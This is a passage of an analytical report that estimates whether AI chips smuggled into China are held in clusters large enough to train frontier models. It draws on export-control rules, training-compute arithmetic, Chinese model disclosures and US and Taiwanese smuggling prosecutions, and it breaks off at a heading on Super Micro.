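# Are smuggled AI chips held in clusters too small to train on?

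## What exactly is being claimed about smuggled chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. "Smuggled" here means physically moved into a country in breach of export controls, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre does not count.

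A national total reveals little about who can train a large model, because training depends on how many chips stand together. One view holds that smuggled chips mostly do not stand together. As an argument it has four steps:

1. Smuggled chips arrive in small lots.
2. Small lots stay in small clusters.
3. Small clusters cannot train important models.
4. So evaders depend on pooling, which means training one model across several sites that exchange data over ordinary long-distance links.

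Here, an evader is any buyer or state that obtains, legally or illegally, computing power that the US government means to deny it. Any of the four steps can fail even if the other three hold.

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes two ways large-scale smuggling might work. Many shell companies could each place small orders with distributors, or a few real cloud companies could serve as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or from the firms that build its servers. The paper's rough forecast for 2025 was 1,500 chips by the first route and 14,000 by the second, with error ranges so wide that the numbers mean little. Only the shell-company route fits the argument that smuggled chips end up in clusters too small to train on. Reporting from inside China gives that route some support. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found many sellers with dozens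 of chips, and a vendor who told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Another vendor described a single order of 2,000. The think tank CNAS searched Chinese online marketplaces for *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Where sellers of servers gave a number, the average stock was about 1,200 chips per listing, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. US prosecutors, meanwhile, allege schemes worth billions of dollars.

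Even if every lot delivered were small, the clusters could still be large, because a buyer can take many deliveries, from one smuggler or several, and put all the chips in the same data hall.

The argument that small clusters can produce only unimportant models relies on two undefined words, "small" and "important". How many chips count as "small" depends on which models count as "important", and both change from year to year. Running a finished model, adapting an existing one or trying out research ideas takes far less hardware than training a leading model from scratch.

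The conclusion about pooling also depends on an unstated premise, that evaders have no better option. They could move the chips to one place, buy chips that the rules permit, use Chinese ones, or rent computing power abroad. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that rented foreign capacity supplies a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power. Pooling could also matter even if the whole argument from small lots is wrong, because a buyer with three large sites might want to join them for a still larger training run.

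### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and its H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more memory. The Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) came next, and Rubin is the newest.

Chips for this work are usually traded in servers, which normally hold eight each, and almost never singly. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has also offered rack systems such as the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet that works as one machine with 72 chips. A colocated cluster is a group of servers or racks at one site, joined by a fast network so that all of them can work on the same training run.

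Training needs a fast network because the chips must exchange large amounts of data at every step. Each group of chips runs a share of the training data through its own copy of the model and computes how every number in the model (every "parameter") should change. The groups must average these corrections before the next step, or their copies would diverge. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. A single 400-gigabit-per-second link, common in AI data centres, carries that in about three seconds, and real clusters use many such links side by side. An ordinary one-gigabit line takes almost 19 minutes. Over a hundred thousand steps, this transfer alone would take three and a half years on the slower line.

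The second reason is that the same model and its working data take up more than a terabyte during training, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within each step. That traffic normally runs over the links inside a server or rack, which are roughly ten times faster again. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, is meant to get around the first of these bottlenecks over long distances.

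### What an H100-equivalent measures

Since buyers hold a mixture of models, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, and its figures imply about 2.5 H100e for a B200. At that rate, a 72-chip rack counts as about 180 H100e. Confusing chips with H100e can therefore lead to large errors. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or 480,000 H100e.

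H100e measures only peak speed, which leaves out other important differences between chips. An H200 counts as one H100e although it has three-quarters more memory than an H100, and memory often limits how fast a trained model can answer. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, also counts as one, although Nvidia cut the speed of its links to other chips by more than half, which slows work that chips must do together. Three A100s match one H100 on paper but draw about 1,200 watts against its 700, and the unit doesn't account for wear on older chips. An H100e total also doesn't show where the chips are, so 10,000 H100e could be in one cluster or spread across fifty.

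### The controls, from October 2022 to the H200

Whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on its model and when it crossed the border, because the rules have changed several times.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export rules, issued the first general controls on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that matched or exceeded the A100 in both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Grunewald and Aird describe how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but had slower links. Chinese companies could lawfully buy those chips for about a year.

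The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their computing performance, in total and relative to their size, so the A800 and H800 also needed a licence. It took effect on November 16, 2023, according to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with plenty of memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, before the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports itself. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion in AI chips into China during the few months of the US restriction.

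In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

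H200s reached China slowly. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance, which he puts at up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland.

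By November, two unnamed people put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One person also told CNA's reporters that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Nvidia's reported sales are a reason for caution about the stockpile figure. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25 for the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Even at $20,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion. Sales in other periods or through other channels might explain part of the gap, but nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures.

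On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US permission still stood. At the end of the month, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, still treated the halt as in force. A lawful H200 in China thus needs a US licence, Beijing's consent to import it and a seller willing to ship, and Nvidia has not been willing since mid-November.

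A further rule, on rented chips, took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a company headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, says the threshold applies to linked data centres combined as well as to single ones. Splitting a rented cluster across connected sites therefore does not exempt it.

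### Possession in China

These are all American rules, and they bind anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the goods. Epoch AI states that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. That statement covers only selling, but it would be odd for buying the chips or keeping them in a data centre to be illegal when selling them openly is lawful, and no known Chinese rule prohibits either. Beijing does limit imports of certain models, as the H200s in Hong Kong show, so bringing chips in without approval may break Chinese rules even if owning them does not.

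Chips smuggled in small lots need not stay in small clusters. People who hoard contraband usually scatter it so that a police raid won't take everything, but a Chinese data-centre owner has no such raid to fear. The owner may worry about a US blacklist or losing Nvidia's technical support, which could be reasons for discretion, but neither makes it necessary to spread servers across many buildings. The controls do raise the price. One person told CNA that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server in late October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, and over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

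### Four quantities and a scale of evidence

Much of the disagreement about cluster sizes comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. Suppose a smuggling ring sends one buyer 20 shipments of 25 servers each. Each consignment (the goods in one shipment) contains 200 chips, and the scheme total (everything the ring has moved) is 4,000. If the buyer has no other chips, its holding is also 4,000. A site has 4,000 chips if the buyer puts everything in one data centre, or 400 if it divides the servers evenly among ten.

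A customs officer who opens one crate would report a small lot, and a prosecutor who adds up the invoices would report a large scheme. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would show how large the cluster is. If the ring had split its 4,000 chips evenly among 20 customers, each would hold only 200. A buyer who received all the chips from three rings of that size could hold 12,000.

Reports also differ in how far along the chips were, and a five-step scale helps to place them:

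1. **Planned.** A tender, a building permit or a licence shows that somebody intends to install the chips or may buy them.
2. **Ordered.** There is a contract or a payment.
3. **Shipped.** The goods have left the seller, and records or witnesses trace them to some point on the route.
4. **Installed.** Somebody has seen or documented the chips in place at a particular site.
5. **Working as one cluster.** There is evidence that the chips share a fast network and have worked together on a training run.

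In the H200 trade, the numbers shrink along this scale. A congressional committee revealed that the US government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Those approved chips count only as planned. The 600,000 in Hong Kong, if the number is right, count as shipped. So do the roughly 10,000 that each of several internet companies obtained, because delivery does not establish that the chips are running, let alone running together.

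The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, those chips were used together for training, but it remains unclear how many there were, how many sites they were spread across, and whether they were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

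## How many chips in one place does a training run need?

Whether a cluster is too small depends on the model and the deadline. A cluster of 256 H100s could train a model with a few billion parameters in days, but it would need about six years to repeat the training computation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### The training formula

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that the chips carry out:

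computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if it never had to wait. For the H100 it is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the figure against which *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models, measures its own efficiency. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into the model. Chips lose the rest mostly while they wait for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one H100 delivers

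989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how much computation clusters of different sizes could do in 90 days, and how long they would need to match each of those totals.

| H100s | Eight-chip servers | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
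|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 × 10²² | 200 years | 5,000 years |
| 256 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 6 years | 156 years |
| 2,048 | 256 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 months | 20 years |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6 days | 5 months |

To finish in 90 days, a GPT-4-sized run needs about 6,500 H100s and a Grok 4-sized run about 160,000. Newer chips reduce the number needed. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the B200 a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, 2.3 times the H100's. The 8-bit measure counts a B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, which is close to that ratio, so the table also works roughly for H100-equivalents.

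### Time and utilisation

A GPT-4-sized run needs about 6,500 chips if it lasts 90 days at 40% utilisation. Over 180 days, it needs about 3,250. If utilisation falls to 20%, it needs about 13,000 chips over 90 days, or about 6,500 over 180.

Forty per cent is a generous assumption, especially for the chips that Chinese companies have. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, which has slower links. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The paper assumes a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers.

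The number of chips needed also depends on the model's design. Most of the Chinese models discussed below are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. This saves a lot of computation but makes it harder to keep the chips busy. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that mean utilisation in its H100 experiments fell from 35.7% for ordinary models to 22.0% for models with 32 experts. The test models had fewer than 600 million parameters, so a large run with skilled engineers could do better. Still, a buyer using the table should allow for up to twice as many chips.

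Larger clusters are interrupted more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. After each failure, the operators must restart from the last saved copy of the model and lose the progress made since.

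Lengthening a training run is easier than adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Competition limits how long a run can usefully last, because a rival that starts later with newer chips and better methods may finish first. A buyer who wants a capable model but doesn't mind being a year behind can therefore use a much smaller cluster than a company racing for the lead.

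### DeepSeek-V3: 2,048 chips

The best historical test is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final stage, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of the time.

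These numbers are consistent with a simple calculation, though some commentators have doubted them, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges. By a common rule, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the chips could complete in the reported hours at 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the chip is faster, so the reported hours don't require unusual efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own formulas: 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million hours. Both checks show that 2,048 chips would have been enough, though they can't prove that DeepSeek used exactly that many.

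Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges its performance comparable or worse. Much of the difference comes from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers contrast their 2,048 chips with rivals' clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands.

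The total in DeepSeek's report covers only the official training run of V3. It excludes earlier research, the trial runs in which engineers compare designs, and R1, the reasoning model that the company built on V3 soon afterwards. These omissions could be large. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax over slightly different periods. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the whole project took between 12 and 29 million chip-hours, or 8 to 19 months on the 2,048-chip cluster.

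That is a reason to want more chips, but not necessarily in the same place. Trial runs are mostly small and independent, so a company could do them on a dozen scattered clusters and keep its one large cluster for the final run. To work quickly, a developer needs several times as many chips as its training cluster contains, but the rest can be in small lots.

Companies in China could legally buy the H800 until late 2023, so DeepSeek's V3 is evidence about cluster size, not about smuggling. This holds even if later allegations that DeepSeek also obtained smuggled chips are true.

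### Chinese models of 2026

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a more recent model, which the Shanghai company StepFun trained on a cluster of 4,096 H800s. The model has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active, and it trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. StepFun claims it performs on a par with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading American models, on reasoning, coding and agent tests.

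The six-operations rule puts this pre-training at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V3's. At 40% utilisation, the full cluster could finish it in about eight days, and around 370 chips could finish it in 90 days. A developer's disclosed cluster may therefore be far larger than the run required. StepFun also needed compute for experiments and extensive reinforcement learning, and a larger cluster let it finish pre-training sooner.

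The estimate is higher for DeepSeek's successor model, V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, or 6,300 at 20%. V4-Pro used less than half of GPT-4's training compute, yet DeepSeek's researchers place it only three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek V4*, said the gap felt wider.

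It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, but DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. ChinaTalk judges that V4 probably still relied on Nvidia hardware.

One Chinese developer, the delivery company Meituan, apparently used a much larger cluster. It trained LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and over 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes the chip count to Meituan, but the newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces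 it to Chinese media and inferences made online, and finds neither the number of chips nor the chip model in Meituan's official material.

If the 50,000-chip figure is right, it marks a large change, because in July 2025 Blablová and Rahman knew of no published training run on more than several thousand Huawei chips. If the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, as many observers infer, they would have matched the peak speed of about 38,000 H100s, and the run would not have used smuggled Nvidia chips.

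### What small clusters can do

A buyer with a few servers can still do a lot, mostly by starting from a model someone else has trained. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, needs very little computation. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) fine-tuned all 284 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910C chips, with the combined rated speed of about 97 H100s. The run had 800 steps, each with 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens. This took at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in two days if the model fitted in its memory.

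Training a large model takes a minimum number of chips to hold its data in memory, and training for longer doesn't lower that number. A common training set-up keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, so a model with 284 billion parameters needs 4.5 terabytes, the memory of 57 H100s. This also applies to mixture-of-experts models, because idle experts still take up memory. Engineers can move some of the working data into the servers' ordinary memory. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a set-up that does this and handles reinforcement learning for a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four servers with 32 B200s.

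One server is enough for training runs on smaller models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models of up to 8 billion parameters on eight H100s, and the longest runs averaged 38 hours.

A few hundred chips are also enough for more ambitious adaptation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the work that turned an existing model into one for Indian languages, including further pre-training with a main phase of 974 billion tokens. The work took about 53,000 H200-hours, not counting tests and discarded runs. A cluster of 256 H200s could do it in about nine days.

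Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, reduces the computation needed even further, because the teacher's developer has already done the most compute-intensive part. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's style of reasoning to V3 in a final stage that took 5,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 208 chips for a day. The teacher can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by the American company Anthropic that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. *SpecOPD* (2026) describes a more modest use, in which two eight-chip servers were enough to train a helper for a 125-billion-parameter model. The helper guesses the next few words and the large model checks them, which speeds up the large model's answers.

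Small clusters can also train models from scratch, if the models are small. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports pre-training models of up to 3.3 billion parameters on 16 B200s. All the runs on that hardware together took 2,240 chip-hours, or about six days. *EngGPT2* (2026), a language model, took about 250,000 chip-hours on older A100s, at a reported cost of €500,000. Its pre-training used 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 18 H100s 90 days at 40% utilisation. Finishing in the same time at the 21% the project achieved would take 34 H100s.

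A few hundred of the newest chips can do more. According to Lablup's report, a group of companies in South Korea trained Solar Open, a mixture of experts with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with a total of 480 B200s (about 1,200 H100e). When the engineers went from 16 servers to all 60, processing speed (presumably per chip) fell from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267 until they retuned the software. The larger run also had a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

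Serving a model, which means answering users, is the use that best suits scattered chips, because each server can handle its own requests without exchanging data with the others. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that one server with four older AMD accelerators ran the 284-billion-parameter model and produced about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests. A shipment of a few servers is therefore immediately useful for serving.

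### How much computation the leading models take

The compute used in the largest training runs is poorly known because developers often keep the exact amount secret (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Outsiders have to infer it from hardware, time and spending. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 33,000 H100s for 90 days. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from a year earlier, as the largest known run.

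There is no known public estimate of how many chips were used to train any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) comes closest. It estimates the total capacity that each of five leading American developers has for research, training and answering users, and that capacity may be spread over many sites and thousands of jobs.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As a rough extrapolation, one more year of that growth after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, or 800,000 H100s for 90 days. But nobody has shown that a developer has done a run this large. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large laboratories have instead put much of their computing power into experiments that make training more efficient.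 It also notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

### Three working thresholds

Three sizes are enough to judge the clusters in the rest of the evidence. They are order-of-magnitude estimates of the H100-equivalents needed at one site, assuming the cluster trains a model within a few months and without help from other clusters.

1. Hundreds of chips can fine-tune and serve even large open models and train small ones from scratch. Near a thousand, they can train a model like Solar Open.
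2. A few thousand, from about 2,000 to 7,000, can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 or V4-Pro, close behind the leaders at its release.
3. About a hundred thousand can match the largest known training run in around five months.

Training runs have used from a few thousand chips to a hundred thousand, and Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 both fall within that range. One Chinese vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. If those were H100s or something similar, and the buyer installed them together, they were enough for a run at the lower end, like DeepSeek-V3's.

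## How large are the shipments in the US and Taiwanese prosecutions?

Court cases give more reliable numbers than vendors do because investigators can use invoices, bank transfers and shipping records. In the US and Taiwanese prosecutions, most of the deliveries that can be counted contained tens of servers each. The schemes as a whole involved anywhere from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands.

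Most of these numbers are still allegations made by prosecutors or investigators in indictments and criminal complaints, and the defendants may contest them. A guilty plea is an admission, but it binds only the person who makes it and may not establish how many chips were shipped. The best support for any quantity below is a guilty plea rather than a trial verdict.

Prosecutors also tend to report the size of shipments in dollars. The figure may cover everything a company ordered, including goods that it never paid for or that officers stopped at the border. To compare a case with a training cluster, one has to work out which goods left the country and roughly how many chips the money bought.

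### From dollars to chips

The case against Greg Lui shows how to do the conversion. Federal agents arrested Lui, who owns a Californian company called Earthmade Computer, on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to buyers in China in 2023 and 2024, by way of Malaysia and Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* gives the details of one purchase order, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. If the rest of the money bought the same kind of machine at the same price, the arithmetic is:

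$7.6 million ÷ 27 ≈ $281,500 per server

$300 million ÷ $281,500 ≈ 1,066 servers

1,066 servers × 8 chips ≈ 8,500 chips

The 27 servers would hold 216 chips, about a fortieth of the scheme's 8,500. That order alone would put the buyer in the smallest of the three size classes. If all 8,500 chips were in one cluster, they could do a GPT-4-sized training run in about ten weeks. But nothing in the charges indicates that one buyer received them all, and prosecutors refer to "buyers".

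This estimate depends heavily on the price per chip. Lui's order works out at about $35,000 per chip, but that includes the servers' processors, memory and network cards. In the Hao Global case, described below, the price was about $23,000 per chip, apparently without the rest of the machine. At that price, $300 million would buy 13,000 chips. If some of the servers held cheaper A100s, the same money would buy more chips with a lower combined speed. A total converted from dollars is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two.

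### Deliveries of tens of servers

The smallest scheme with a clear count involved Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never sold any real estate. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used it to buy chips for China. Prosecutors describe four exports. The first two took a total of 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, so the larger of the two contained at least 200. Officers stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s.

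The 400 A100s that got through equal only 126 H100-equivalents. If each of the ten machines held the usual eight chips, officers stopped 130 H100-equivalents, slightly more than was delivered. Even if all four exports had succeeded and gone to one data centre, the buyer would have had about 256 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size is useful for fine-tuning, but would need more than a year to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Prosecutors traced only $3.89 million in transfers from China to the group.

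The Taiwanese case involves newer chips. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from the server maker Super Micro, with exporting servers containing B300 chips. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that of the 74 servers prosecutors say reached mainland China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

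The 74 servers held eight chips each, or 592 in total. A B300 has roughly the same 8-bit speed as a B200, so these would count as nearly 1,500 H100-equivalents. The 50 servers that went through Indonesia would count as about 1,000, although they may have travelled in more than one consignment. If the other 56 servers had also arrived, the total would have been about 2,600 H100-equivalents, more than in the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. A scheme of 130 servers can therefore be large enough to matter for training if the servers contain Blackwell chips. In 2023, the same number of servers with A100s would have supplied about an eighth as much computing power.

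A scheme can also involve many shipments whose individual sizes are unknown. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, alleging that it had sent at least 20 shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia.

### Hao Global: 7,000 chips ordered, about a third paid for

Alan Hao Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities.

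Attempted exports account for most of the money. The Wire China reports that, according to his plea agreement, Hsu initially agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from the computer company Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo says that Hsu lied to it about his identity and the goods' destination, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report based on court documents, reports that Hao Global paid $53 million. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, told reporters that the authorities had kept about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

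*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit in a related case, gives a similar figure. It states that a Houston company whose description matches Hao Global bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a "U.S. Global Technology Company". Shipping records show that chips from those purchases reached China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

The average price was about $23,000 per chip ($160 million for 7,000 chips). At that price, the $53 million that Hao Global paid would have bought about 2,300 chips, and $60 million would have bought about 2,600. The number that reached China may be lower still, because officers seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, and some may have been Hsu's. The payment records make it very unlikely that $160 million worth of chips were delivered to Chinese businesses, although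 CyberScoop reported that, according to the plea agreement, Hao Global sold them that many.

An order for 7,000 H100s and H200s was large enough to complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about three months. The 2,300 to 2,600 chips that Hsu could have sent were enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 if one buyer received nearly all of them and put them in one place.

It is less clear how Hsu divided the goods into shipments. Fox describes goods that were picked up from the supplier's distribution centre on March 14, 2025, and reached a warehouse in New York the next day. The warehouse company's orders typically listed the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions. The Justice Department's release gives only totals.

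Prosecutors have charged two other men in connection with the same network. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who heads an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of helping to export chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong. Hsu's plea does not establish their guilt. Fox mentions a separate batch of Nvidia chips that Yuan's company stored and eventually shipped for the Hong Kong firm, so the network probably moved more chips than Hsu bought.

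### An order for 600 restricted servers

The largest single order with a published server count was never shipped. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom US authorities took into custody in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Six hundred of the servers contained restricted chips.

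English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024. The seller then noticed the Chinese company among the contacts, the chip manufacturer could not verify the supposed Thai user, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried and failed to order another 500 restricted servers in the name of a second Thai company.

At eight chips per server, the first order would have supplied 4,800 restricted chips and the second 4,000. Either order would have been enough for a training run in the middle size class, which includes DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro. The average price of about $227,000 per server is close to the price in the Lui case. The 150 unrestricted machines were presumably cheaper, which would put the price of the restricted servers even closer.

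A failed order is poor evidence of what Chinese data centres contain, but it does show that, in the prosecutors' account, these brokers were trying to buy servers by the hundred. Small orders might get through more often, because a $170 million purchase by an unfamiliar company raises questions that an order for 27 servers may not.

### Super Micro: $510 million in about three weeks

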